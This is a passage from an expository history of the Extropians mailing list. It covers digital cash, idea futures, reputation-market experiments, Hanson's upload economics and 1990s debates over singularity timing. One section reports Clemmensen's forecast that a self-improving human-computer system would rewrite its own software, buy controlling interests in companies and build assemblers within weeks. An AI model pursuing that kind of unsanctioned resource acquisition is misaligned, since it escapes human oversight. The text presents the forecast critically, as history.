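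### Money without names

Most Extropians expected cryptography to do more than contracts to free people from the state. Tim May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel, argued in his 1988 "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" that strong encryption would weaken governments as printing weakened the medieval guilds. If two people can trade without anyone learning who they are or what they sold, nobody can tax or regulate the trade. May's email signature listed the expected results, ending with "collapse of governments".

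The plans also needed untraceable money. In the 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum had worked out how a bank could issue coins that it could recognise but not trace. Ann's computer picks a random serial number m and disguises it by multiplying it by r^e, where r is another random number and e is part of the bank's public key. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power d. The bank has chosen its keys so that the powers e and d cancel out, so the result is m^d × r. Ann divides by r to get m^d, the bank's signature on a number that it has never seen.

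These calculations use remainders after division by a fixed number n, which is very large in practice. With small values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, let Ann's coin be 5 and her r be 2. She sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves remainder 7. The bank raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. Ann halves this to get 14. Anyone can check the coin by cubing 14 to get 2,744, which leaves remainder 5.

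A coin made of numbers is easy to copy, so the bank also has to keep a list of the coins already spent. In the version Finney (1994) explained to the Cypherpunks in *the value of money*, the bank checks each coin at every payment. The bank learns that somebody paid Bob, but not that Ann did.

Finney had already written seven pages on the subject in the tenth issue of *Extropy*, in early 1993, according to *Digital Cash*, a chapter in a history of Bitcoin's forerunners. Nick Szabo moved to Amsterdam to work for Chaum's company, DigiCash. In 1995 the magazine devoted most of an issue to money. In it, More described Hayek's proposal that private firms should issue competing currencies. Hayek thought competition would discipline the issuers because people would abandon any currency that lost value, whereas citizens of a country with a bad central bank had no alternative.

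Digital cash had two weaknesses as a way to avoid the state. It depended on a bank with a physical address, which a government could close even if it couldn't read the payments. People also need food and housing, and a tax collector can find a house without decrypting anything. May's argument works best for goods that are themselves information. These were a small part of the economy in 1995, but the Extropians expected them to become most of it, and an upload (a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer) might need little else.

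### Idea futures and fact forums

Institutions also have to find out what is true before they can act on it. The royal commission on the motor car in Collingridge's example was diligent, but it worried about dust rather than the car's larger effects. In *Extropy*, Hanson proposed a remedy he called idea futures, a market in which people bet on disputed claims about science and the future. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) described it as borrowing tricks from the stock market to speed up human thought.

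In 1993, for example, it was an open question whether a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1999. A bank could sell a pair of coupons on this claim for one dollar. One coupon pays a dollar if the claim comes true and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. If the "yes" coupon trades at 60 cents and the "no" coupon at 40, and Ann thinks the chance is 80 percent, she can buy a pair and sell the "no". Her "yes" coupon has then cost her 60 cents, and she thinks it is worth 80. As people like Ann keep buying, the price rises, and anyone can read it as the market's estimate of the probability. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so Ann would have made 40 cents. A loud pundit who had refused to bet would have made nothing, and one who had bet on Kasparov would have lost money.

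The method works better for bets on chess than for bets on the singularity. At 5 percent interest, a dollar payable in 2030 was worth about 16 cents in 1993, so even someone certain of Vinge's forecast would not have paid more than that for the coupon. Making coupons payable in shares of an investment fund would solve this problem, but someone who bet that the human era would end might still be unable to collect. A judge must also decide whether each claim came true, which is much easier for a chess match than for "superhuman intelligence". American gambling law also hindered betting with real money, though enthusiasts opened a play-money version on the web in 1994.

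Eric Drexler had suggested two other aids to public judgment in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced many Extropians to nanotechnology. The first was the fact forum, adapted from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a science court. Each side in a technical dispute writes down the factual claims it considers most important, and the other side accepts or challenges each one. A neutral referee keeps the argument to facts rather than policy, and a panel gives its opinion on whatever the two sides cannot settle. The forum then publishes a list of what everyone accepts and what remains in doubt. A government task force recommended a trial of the science court in 1976, but it never became a permanent institution. Its authority would have depended on politicians wanting an answer, and in a dispute over a dangerous technology some politicians usually prefer to leave the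 question unresolved.

The second was hypertext publishing. Drexler noticed that a refutation seldom reaches the people who read the original mistake. In the network he proposed, links would run both ways, so that anyone reading a claim could immediately see who had criticised it. A claim that had been public for a while without drawing a good objection would be more credible for it. The World Wide Web, which arrived a few years later, let critics link to a page but did not show those links to the page's readers.

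### The list as a laboratory

The Extropians tried several of these ideas on themselves, which is more than most political theorists do. In January 1997, when the Cypherpunks were considering something similar, May (1997), in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, described from memory what had happened on the Extropians list between 1992 and 1994. (He had left in January 1994, so the end of the story came from friends.)

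The most ambitious trial was the Hawthorne Exchange, a market in reputations. Members traded shares in people, organisations and ideas using a currency called the thorne, and the exchange posted its prices to the list every night. The *Extropians Digest* (1993) of 26 July lists more than sixty symbols, including MORE, ALCOR, AI and PPL, which presumably stood for privately produced law. By 9 August, shares in Vinge had last traded at 0.2 thornes and shares in God at 0.1.

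Moneyness' *The bootstrapping of Thorne, Magic Money, and Cyberbucks* (2017), a blogger's history of such currencies, puts the exchange rate at between 100 and 1,000 thornes to the dollar. At that rate, everything listed on 9 August was worth between $420 and $4,200, four fifths of it in shares of the exchange itself. Prices were volatile. The last recorded trade in Finney's reputation was at 10 thornes on 26 July and at 0.75 two weeks later, though his actual standing can't have fallen by nine tenths in that time.

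May moved the market with only $15. He spent it on thornes from a member who had no use for them, then bought shares in himself, and their price rose. He had the largest portfolio on the list when he left, but he gained little from it. In his *Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the cypherpunks' ideas, he complained that trading was too thin for the thornes to do him any good. Finney had warned that the shares had no grounding "other than the whim of their owners" and that the market would collapse, and it closed in 1994.

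Finney's objection does not apply to idea futures. A coupon on a chess match pays a dollar or nothing on a set date, which pulls its price towards somebody's honest estimate of the odds. A share in Finney's reputation never paid anything, so its price depended only on what the next buyer would offer. The failure of the Hawthorne Exchange is therefore evidence against markets without a payoff, but little evidence against Hanson's proposal.

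Private law did worse. Members with a grievance could bring a case before any protection service they liked, and anyone could start a service. May founded one with himself as the only member, which the list's rules allowed, and so became his own legal system. He called this part of the experiment "the most absurd of all". In Friedman's theory, firms compromise because fighting costs money and customers can leave, but a protection firm on a mailing list cost nothing to run and had nothing to lose. Without those pressures, the trial could not refute the theory, but it did expose a gap in it. Somebody must decide what counts as a protection firm before competition can begin, and on the list that decision fell to whoever ran the server.

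May thought the experiments had also damaged the list. Members spent much of their time arguing about the systems' design and looking for loopholes, and the quarrels became nastier. The filters that let subscribers block each other used so much computing time that the managers introduced a fee, partly to pay for it. Membership fell, and May heard from friends that posting then dropped very low, which would explain some of the slump of 1994. He still thought such institutions might work eventually, and wished somebody would write up the results.

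People, mostly Cypherpunks, tried out digital cash at about the same time. In February 1994, an anonymous programmer released Magic Money, a kit that let anyone issue Chaum's kind of coin. Chaum held a patent on the method, so users were technically breaking the law. Within months people had created Tacky Tokens, GhostMarks, DigiFrancs and NexusBucks, but by May Finney reported that people offering services for the money had found no customers. DigiCash then gave 100 "cyberbucks" to each of its first 10,000 applicants. According to Moneyness, about a hundred online shops accepted them and a small market priced them at around five cents each, which made the maximum issue of a million worth about $50,000. But everyone knew that the coins would be useless once the company switched off its server, and by 1997 the Cypherpunks had almost stopped mentioning them.

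These projects didn't need a legislature's approval, a majority or a permit, and their users were enthusiasts who understood the technology. The new institutions still stalled, because money and courts are of little use until other people adopt them, and persuading people takes time even when the software can be written quickly. Ogburn had listed both habit and vested interests as obstacles, and the Extropians had found a way around only the vested interests.

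### Hanson's copyable workers

Hanson's most influential contribution to the magazine, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), did not depend on people adopting any new institution. He asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone learned to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. After nine years in AI research, he thought this quite likely. Copying a brain requires a good model of each small part, such as a cell or a synapse, and a map of the connections, but not an understanding of how the whole brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does.

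Hanson estimated that nanotechnology might fit an upload into a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, living about 260 times as fast as a person. Vinge, who commented on a draft, called this kind of speedup "weak superhumanity" and thought even that could not be contained. Hanson was more interested in the possibility that uploads could be copied, because he could use standard economics to analyse a sudden abundance of workers.

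His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered a loan to buy a second computer brain and run a copy of herself on it. The copy must earn its living costs and repay the loan. As long as lawyers' wages more than cover both, the copy has a life worth living and the lender makes a profit. If a brain and body cost $100,000, lenders want 10 percent a year, and an upload can live on $5,000, copying is profitable until wages fall to $15,000. If hardware halves in price, wages fall to $10,000. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves at such wages, the few who were willing could fill every vacancy, and copies of this one lawyer would soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

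Hanson expected evolution to favor capable people who were happy to live on little. Lenders would seek them out, and their copies would come to make up most of the population. These copies would value life even when it was hard or short, and many would regard ending a copy as no more serious than forgetting what they did at a party.

Owners of capital would do very well, because cheap labour makes whatever is used with it more valuable. In a footnote, Hanson uses the textbook model in which output is the product of capital and labour, each raised to a power. If the exponents are one third for capital and two thirds for labour, and uploads multiply the workforce by 1,000 while capital stays the same, output and the income from each unit of capital rise a hundredfold, while wages fall to a tenth. A family that had earned $99 from work for every $1 from investments would get $9.90 from work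 and $100 from investments, leaving it slightly better off, while a family with no investments would lose nine tenths of its income.

Hanson therefore advised readers to diversify by holding shares and property and, if possible, by selling a fraction of their future wages in exchange for other assets. He thought governments should permit uploading and copying. If voters insisted on action, taxing uploads and paying the losers would be better than a ban, since a tax would preserve most of the new wealth. He pointed out that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the rich. Without a world government, a ban would only delay uploading, and he thought delay was harmful. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first uploads would be cheaper and faster, and copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly all the jobs before anyone else could enter.

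He also proposed practical answers to some of the legal puzzles that copied minds create. If one copy commits a crime, the law could hold all the copies responsible and fine them, and the copies could insure themselves as a group against the crimes of their worst member.

The scenario directly challenges the idea that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds. Hanson granted that he couldn't project beyond the point where people learned to redesign minds or build better ones. But he described an era before that point, possibly a very long one for those living at upload speed, in which supply and demand work as usual. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he typically responds to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

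In this argument, the comfortable outcome for ordinary people depends entirely on uploads repaying their loans and respecting old property titles. Hanson asked why uploads should revolt, when short people don't rise up and kill the tall. He argued that groups that live and trade together have too many ties to turn on each other, and that rebels know they might be the next victims. He therefore advised against segregating uploads, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. His reasoning is sensible for societies in which everyone lives at roughly the same speed. But if a property dispute takes a human court a year, fast uploads would experience a 260-year wait, and they might well set up their own courts. Hanson conceded that political systems had often failed to find deals that benefit everyone, and could well fail again.

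### The charge of indifference

Journalists mostly found all this funny. Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", published in *Wired* in October 1994, introduced the movement to its largest audience yet. Regis described a party where a guest dressed in black vinyl as the State led another guest, the Taxpayer, on a leash.

In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that West Coast technology enthusiasts had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with the free-market economics of the right, and had come to believe that technology alone would make government obsolete. They called the Extropians a cult that dreamed of leaving the human body behind. Their main objection was that American taxpayers had funded much of early computing and the network that became the internet, so government had largely created the technology that was supposed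 to replace it. They also thought the new freedoms would go to a well-paid minority while poor Californians stayed offline.

The history is right, and the Extropians' own careers support it. NASA had sponsored the symposium where Vinge presented his paper, and Hanson had worked for the agency. In the 1996 *Principles*, More conceded that planned orders "have their place". But the Extropians claimed that governments were too slow to cope with the results of a technology, and that can be true even when a government paid for the technology. The point about the poor is more damaging to them, because Hanson's own model makes the same division, between people with investments and people without.

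Critics most often quote a remark by Hans Moravec. In 1993, the writer Mark Dery asked him about the social and economic effects of the robots he foresaw. Moravec replied that these effects were "largely irrelevant", because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery objected to comparing people at the bottom of the economic ladder with extinct reptiles, Moravec said he would make the comparison. The exchange appears in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), an essay by an AI researcher who knew several of the Extropians.

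Moravec did not always think so. In the same year he sent the list a chapter called *The Age of Robots*, which is full of economics. The chapter repeated what he had told the Vision-21 panel, that voters would live on taxes from the automated companies, and explained why the companies would keep paying. A robot version of corporate law, built into the machines, would make them obey, and police one another. Any mind that wanted to grow without limit would have to leave for space, where no law applied and slower minds would be eaten.

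In a severe review in the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July 1993, Hanson found Moravec sloppier in economics and political science than in physics. He said the same of nearly all futurists, which was one reason he wanted to study these subjects. He asked why, if people could build laws into robots on Earth, they could not do so in space, and what would protect the slow and generous on Earth if competition would destroy them in space. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had set one on Earth and the other in space. The remark to Dery seems to describe only the vision set in space.

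Goertzel complained more broadly that the Extropians had combined technological optimism with a libertarianism that had no room for compassion. Some years earlier he had argued on the list that compassion was a universal value, and got a few flames and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand. He recalled that his late friend Alexander Chislenko, a list member who had helped with the debates over reputation systems, once said, half joking, that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate, yet was unfailingly generous in person. Goertzel accepted that unregulated technology might eventually make everyone richer, but Extropians wrote so little about how this would happen that he wondered whether they believed it.

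That criticism is unfair to Hanson, who spent much of his 1994 paper on who would lose and how to compensate them, and told politicians to tax the winners if they had to. But it applies to Moravec's remark and to much of the *Principles*, where More wrote at length about personal responsibility and hardly at all about people who start with nothing. James Hughes, a sociologist and fellow transhumanist, later made the same criticism.

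Historians have been more curious about the Extropians than hostile to them. Finn Brunton, who gives them a large part in *Digital Cash* (2019), treats new currencies as bets on a particular future, since people accept a token only if they expect others to want it later. In *Trading in Atoms for Bits*, he traces digital money partly to "beliefs about the next ten thousand years". For the Extropians this was close to literal, as several of them had arranged to be frozen and would need savings that outlasted any existing government. Apolline Taillandier, who studies transhumanism as political thought, followed the movement's later change of mood in her essay "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat" (2021).

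## 1996 to 1998: forecasts of sudden change and the economic objection

Institutions can adapt to a change that comes late enough or slowly enough, so judging their chances required estimating when the singularity would begin and how long the change would take. Between 1996 and 1998, list members offered dates from 2006 to about 2150, and durations from a few hours to several decades. They gave little support for most of the dates. Their arguments about speed were better, because people could analyse whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one quicker to find.

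### Spike and swell

During 1996 the list discussed two pictures of the coming change. Dan Clemmensen, a member who followed data communications and software tools, later summarised them. In a "spike", a small group sets off an abrupt change from the existing civilisation to its successor. In a "swell", many more people take part in the early stages and the transition lasts longer. In May 1998, after an exchange with Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and neuroscientist, Clemmensen spelled out the difference:

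| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | Much of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, which may include people | Probably many |

He thought the two sides disagreed about one assumption, whether the first users of an invention can solve the next problem themselves. Suppose somebody invents a much better way of connecting people to computers, and it makes its users a little cleverer. On the spike view, the same few users can then solve a problem in, say, computer networking, which makes them cleverer again. On the swell view, they don't know enough about networks, so the invention has to spread to a laboratory of network specialists, who learn to use it and then do their own work at their own pace. Each round of a swell therefore includes publishing,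 hiring and training.

Clemmensen granted that the historical evidence favoured a swell over a spike. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more capable, and none had led to a spike. He replied that a spike can happen only once, so history is no guide. He was right, but the same is true of unprecedented events that never happen, so the case for a spike had to explain what would cause one.

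He had proposed one two years earlier. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) expected a partnership between computers on the internet and one or more people to cross the threshold first. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computers stored, searched and calculated. The screen would present a problem as a moving picture, as in a flight simulator or the game Doom, and the user would respond with a joystick and a microphone. Clemmensen thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough and only the software was missing. He liked the plan because it needed no breakthrough in artificial intelligence or neuroscience.

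Clemmensen predicted that once the partnership was modestly more inventive than the cleverest human, it would start rewriting its own software. Within a few hours it would be making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. To get factories, it would then buy controlling interests in suitable companies and order new machine tools. He estimated that a mind of human ability would need between a few days and three weeks for this stage, and that the new entity might need only hours. After that it would build nanotechnological assemblers, which make other machines atom by atom, and he declined to predict anything further.

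The second stage is the doubtful one because it depends on institutions. Under American law at the time, an ordinary share purchase took three business days to settle. The buyer of a large company generally had to notify the government and then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. A very clever buyer might break these rules or look for firms too small to fall under them, but Clemmensen didn't discuss the rules. Yudkowsky saw a possible way around the companies. He wrote that the transition could take considerably less than two weeks if anyone had connected a protein synthesis machine to the internet.

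Clemmensen worried about what people would do in the meantime. Frightened organisations might shut down the networks, which by then would be essential to nearly all economic activity. Workers might realise their jobs no longer mattered and stop turning up, although somebody would still have to run the power stations and deliver food for a few weeks.

He nevertheless wanted the singularity as soon as possible. He argued that the resulting entity would be either good or bad. If it was bad, any delay was likely to be futile, and if it was good, people would die waiting for it. He thought trying to design a good one was also futile, because another group would reach the singularity first or the entity would outgrow its design. The weak step is the claim that delaying a bad entity is futile. In the mid-1990s about 5.8 billion people were alive and about 50 million died each year. A year's delay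 would mean 50 million deaths that a good entity could have prevented, but it would give 5.8 billion people another year of life if the entity was going to kill everybody. Delay therefore has some value even if nobody can influence which kind of entity arrives.

The April 1996 text places the singularity only in the "near future". The following month Clemmensen predicted that it would come within a decade. In January 2002 he described the figure as arbitrary, but said he still believed it was correct.

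The 1996 discussion became the core of *The Spike* (1997), a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who added material on Moravec's robots and Drexler's nanotechnology. The index includes nearly all the list members who took part, and Broderick quotes many of them at length. Halfway through writing the book, he told the list that his title was shorter than Vinge's term and easier for readers without a background in physics or mathematics.

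Broderick and Clemmensen used "spike" differently. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) explained that he had only wanted a memorable synonym for Vinge's singularity. He did not expect the rupture to happen overnight, or even within a year, and he thought it would recede like a horizon as people approached it. Clemmensen apologised and went back to calling his own idea a "phase change". When More said in 2001 that he expected a swell, Broderick (2001) replied in *That swell spike* that the difference was a matter of perspective. If a curve stays almost flat for thousands of years and then climbs for a few decades, the climb looks like a spike on the graph and feels like a swell to the people living through it.

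Whether institutions could keep pace with a swell depends on how long it lasts compared with their own delays. Ogburn's shortest lag for accident law was 45 years. A ten-year swell would end long before a law that slow arrived, so for institutions it would differ little from a spike. Legislatures working at their usual speed would have time to respond only if the swell lasted several decades.

### Doubling times that shrink

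Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the simplest mathematical argument for a sudden change in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". People double the speed of computers about every two years, although their own brains never get any faster. At that rate, he estimated, computers would match human ability in about 2035. If computers then took over the work of designing computers, the first doubling would still take two years. But the designers would then think twice as fast, so they would do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4 years, so computing power would be infinite by 2039.

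In this model, the machines' speed after t years is 4/(4 − t) times their starting speed, which is 2 times after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. The speed is again proportional to 1/x, where x is the time remaining. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. Two minutes before the four years are up, the machines would be about a million times as fast as at the start, and they would have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation.

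Manufacturing is the obvious problem. Suppose six months of the original two years go into building and testing chips, and faster thinking can't shorten this. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, but never less than six. Computers would end up improving four times as fast as before, but their growth would be an ordinary exponential and would never reach infinity.

Objections began almost as soon as Yudkowsky posted the model to the list. In November 1996, Hanson pointed out that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also asked Yudkowsky to justify the premise that a doubling takes two years of the designers' own time, however fast they think. Eugene Leitl, another member, denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, arguing that the speed at which computers could fetch data from memory was hardly rising.

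The fullest exchange came in September 1998, during *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate Hanson organised on the list. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson called Yudkowsky's model the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, then considered two readings of it. If the doubling time depends on the thinking of all humanity, it should have fallen as humanity grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall. If it depends only on hardware designers, their numbers had grown too, and the doubling time had still not fallen to match. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures, and doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

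The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues later found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This confirms what Hanson suspected, but it weakens the model only slightly. Spread over some twenty doublings, a factor of 18 means that each doubling took about 15 percent more work than the one before, which stretches the total in Yudkowsky's series from 4 years to about 4.7. The acceleration would disappear only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last. The history of Moore's law is therefore no obstacle to a runaway if research is all it takes, and the chip factories are a much better objection.

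Damien Sullivan, another participant, disputed the assumption that chip designers were unaided minds. He wrote that they already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the loop that Yudkowsky expected in 2035 was already running and had produced steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky eventually accepted much of this. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written about ten years later, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, or received sealed machines from ten years in the future. He thought progress would slow down or speed up far less than proportionally. His case then depends on speeding up the engineers themselves, which no chip had yet done.

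Hanson also had two broader objections, aimed at Vinge as much as at Yudkowsky. The first was that people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further study eventually adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average intelligence test scores had risen a great deal over the century, though at a steady rate. Design software had made engineers more capable, but their tasks had also become harder.

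His second objection was that a one-time gain in intelligence raises output once but does not change the growth rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3 percent a year. If everybody suddenly becomes 10 percent more productive, it produces 110. A year later it produces 113.3, so it is still growing by 3 percent. The growth rate rises only if people keep making such gains. Yudkowsky expected repeated gains because each generation of machines would design the next. The objection therefore weakens his case only if later gains are also much harder to find.

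Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had mistaken an introduction for a technical argument. He had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback, and he agreed that it was implausible as a forecast. It assumed that machines would have exactly human abilities and that the doublings would continue forever. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed up progress. He defended the more modest claim that once technology can improve intelligence, we can no longer use the human record to predict how fast progress will go.

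This reply drops the numbers but keeps the claim of positive feedback. Money in a savings account also grows by positive feedback, and it never becomes infinite. Whether feedback produces a runaway depends on how much each gain helps with the next, and Yudkowsky had just withdrawn his only estimate of that. Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen that month, still believed he could create a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He relied on Drexler for the claim about fast hardware, and remarked that technical experts seemed to think their own disciplines would not fail. On the same day, he posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which everyone has an amateur's grasp of the other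 fields and trusts his own field most.

### Hanson's slow and fast economies

Hal Finney suggested another route to rapid growth. If computing power kept rising, the world's computers would have more of it than all human brains within a few decades, and problem-solving ability might then grow as fast as computing did. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be a drastic change, since the world economy took about twenty years to double at 1990s growth rates.

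Hanson (1998) had already worked out what growth of this kind would require. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* treats the world economy as a single market for capital, meaning anything that helps to make products, including people's skills. Technology determines the demand for capital, because it determines which investment projects are possible. People fund the most profitable projects first, so the more capital they invest, the less profitable the last project is. Human nature determines the supply, because people must be willing to consume less now in order to consume more later.

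How willing they are depends on how heavily they discount the future. Hanson used a rate of 3 percent a year, at which a benefit loses half its value if it comes 23 years later. He thought evolution had set this rate, since a child carries only half of a parent's genes and the next generation takes about that long to arrive. Savers want a return of 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. (People who expect to be richer anyway need a stronger reason to save.)

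This leads to two different modes of growth. In the slow mode, better technology creates more projects worth funding, people save a larger share to fund them, and the rate of return hardly moves. A few brilliant inventions make little difference, because investors race to be first. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very profitable opportunities in the 1990s, but many firms had earlier spent heavily trying to win that position. Hanson argued that such races start as soon as a project looks barely worthwhile and use up most of the extra profit. Growth therefore depends on the worst project that investors still fund rather than the best one.

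People can't keep raising the share they save forever. As they approach the limit, extra saving can no longer absorb the improvements in technology, and returns and growth shoot up. This is the fast mode. With Hanson's standard assumption about risk, total growth is

(p − n) × x / (1 − x),

where p is the discount rate, n is population growth and x is what he called the savings fraction. That fraction is the share of capital used to make more capital, divided by the share of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor. (Hanson's appendix presents the result as growth per person, but his own table fits only if it includes population growth.) For 1995, he had p = 3 percent, n = 1.4 percent and x = 68 percent, which gives growth of 3.4 percent a year. Keep the first two numbers and raise x to 90 percent, and growth is 14 percent. At 95 percent it is 30 percent, and at 99 percent the economy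 more than doubles in a year.

To push the economy into the fast mode, a technology must therefore raise the return on the worst investment anyone in the world makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Investments must also, on balance, benefit people other than the investors, and population growth must stay below about twice its 1990s rate.

The first condition is so demanding because production needs many inputs, and whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest. Even if generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would still pay most of the current price, which mainly covers transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training people to understand both computers and a particular business was not. Hanson's list of possible bottlenecks includes legal adjudication and regulatory approval alongside land, energy and raw materials. He had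 no separate theory of institutions, but in his model, if courts and regulators take as long as ever to approve each project, they limit growth just as a shortage of copper would.

He concluded that no single technology was likely to trigger the fast mode quickly, but that all new technologies together might trigger it slowly. He estimated that the savings fraction had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in about 2150.

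Nick Bostrom, in a comment published with Hanson's paper, called this extrapolation "especially problematic". Hanson had described the 1750 figure as very crude, and without it there were only three data points. Bostrom also asked how far the date would move if the assumptions changed. With a discount rate of 4 percent instead of 3, a straight line through 1825 and 1995 reaches 100 percent in about 2245, and with 2.5 percent it does so in about 2110. Hanson said he had offered the date mainly to show where the economy had been within the model, and that he didn't expect better data to show a straight line.

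Bostrom also proposed superintelligence together with nanotechnology as a candidate for the special technology. He thought the pair would be broad enough, and that either would soon lead to the other. But he thought the social consequences might then invalidate the model, since property rights might become unenforceable and there might no longer be many competing agents. Hanson agreed that both technologies could have very wide uses, but doubted that early breakthroughs in either would lead quickly to more advanced ones. He added that a collapse of property rights would change the model's parameters, perhaps dramatically, but would not invalidate it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the speed of breakthroughs, and the growth model could not resolve that question.

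Hanson's own earlier work raises a further difficulty. In the paper, he assumes that future investors will have roughly the preferences evolution gave us, and he treats population growth as external to the economy. But the uploads in his 1994 article are workers whom investors can manufacture, and evolution among their copies would favour unusual preferences. Copyable workers would also relieve the bottleneck he used as an example, because a firm could train one specialist and copy her. Hanson partly acknowledged this in his contribution to the September debate, where he accepted that removing the biological limits on reproducing "human" capital could bring spurts of growth. His argument is strong against a technology that improves one input, such as cheap electricity or faster chips, but much weaker against one that replaces workers in general, which is the kind the singularity's supporters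 had in mind.

### From 2006 to never

Nobody else derived a date from a theory of the whole economy. In October 1997, Yudkowsky told the list that the most probable year was 2008, based on his "oddest calculating method yet". He calculated that between 1980 and 1995 the estimated date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier each year. If that continued, the estimated date would be the current date by the middle of 2007, which he rounded up to 2008. He was half joking, but admitted that he found the argument strangely compelling.

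The same kind of reasoning can equally support the opposite conclusion. In the mid-1960s Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, about 35 years off, and in 1993 Vinge allowed thirty years. If that pattern continued, the predicted date would move back by nearly a year every year and take a very long time to arrive. But both patterns come from past forecasts, which are poor evidence about machines, and the earlier errors don't show that the next forecast will be wrong.

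Yudkowsky did not put much weight on 2008 either. In the same message, he wrote that the singularity could occur any day. For all anyone knew at the time, it might have happened in the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules. In a more practical prediction, Yudkowsky expected several years to pass before large investors took an interest, and offered two-to-one odds that either the singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years after they did.

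More conventional estimates relied on hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom's paper from the same period, argues for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. It puts the doubling time of processor speed at eighteen months, down from two years about fifteen years earlier. (With that figure, Yudkowsky's series would add up to three years instead of four.) Broderick gave a looser estimate of around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. These dates leave institutions roughly two to five decades to prepare, compared with one decade under Clemmensen's date, and even five decades would only just cover Ogburn's shortest lag.

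Vinge joined the debate in September 1998 but gave no new date. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim covers the speed of the change. Hanson, who had tried to keep the discussion on Vinge's analysis, gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on or defend them.

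Vinge ranked his scenarios, though he said that betting on them would be really foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising in networks of many small processors. Such networks had impressed him since 1993. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Two slower routes tied for third. One was amplifying human intelligence, which he had recommended in 1993 and now thought might develop slowly before becoming explosive. The other was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are growing together into a single organism, which would probably mean a very gentle takeoff.

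He attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so we can't know how far apart he thought they were. But the order is awkward for anyone planning reforms, because gradual change, which would give institutions both a reason to adapt and the time to do it, came third at best. In the scenario he considered most likely, institutions would have a few hundred hours to respond, and in the next most likely there would be no singularity.

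## October 1997: the dispute over whether politics and economics matter before a singularity

Someone who expected the singularity within ten or thirty years had to decide how much to care about ordinary politics in the meantime. Members of the Extropians list argued about this in two threads over nine days in October 1997.

The first thread began as a discussion of Broderick's book. Mitchell Porter, an Australian member, had recently visited Zyvex, a Texas company trying to build nanotechnological assemblers. On 3 October, in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Porter (1997) said he had finally got a copy of the book and gave his own forecast. He thought somebody might build an assembler by 2005 or even 2000. Everything would then go "haywire", first politically, as the powerful scrambled for a stake, and then economically, as machines that could make almost anything became widespread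 and most people perhaps quit their jobs. This might last months or only weeks, until the first fast minds of roughly human ability ended it.

Dan Clemmensen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen, joined in to compare how radical their forecasts were. On 5 October, Clemmensen told Yudkowsky that finding his work had made him feel less like a religious crank. He also complained that the list spent too much time on "irrelevant issues of economics and politics" when neither the economy nor politics would change significantly before the singularity. "There's not enough time," he wrote, "even if the event occurs in 2025."

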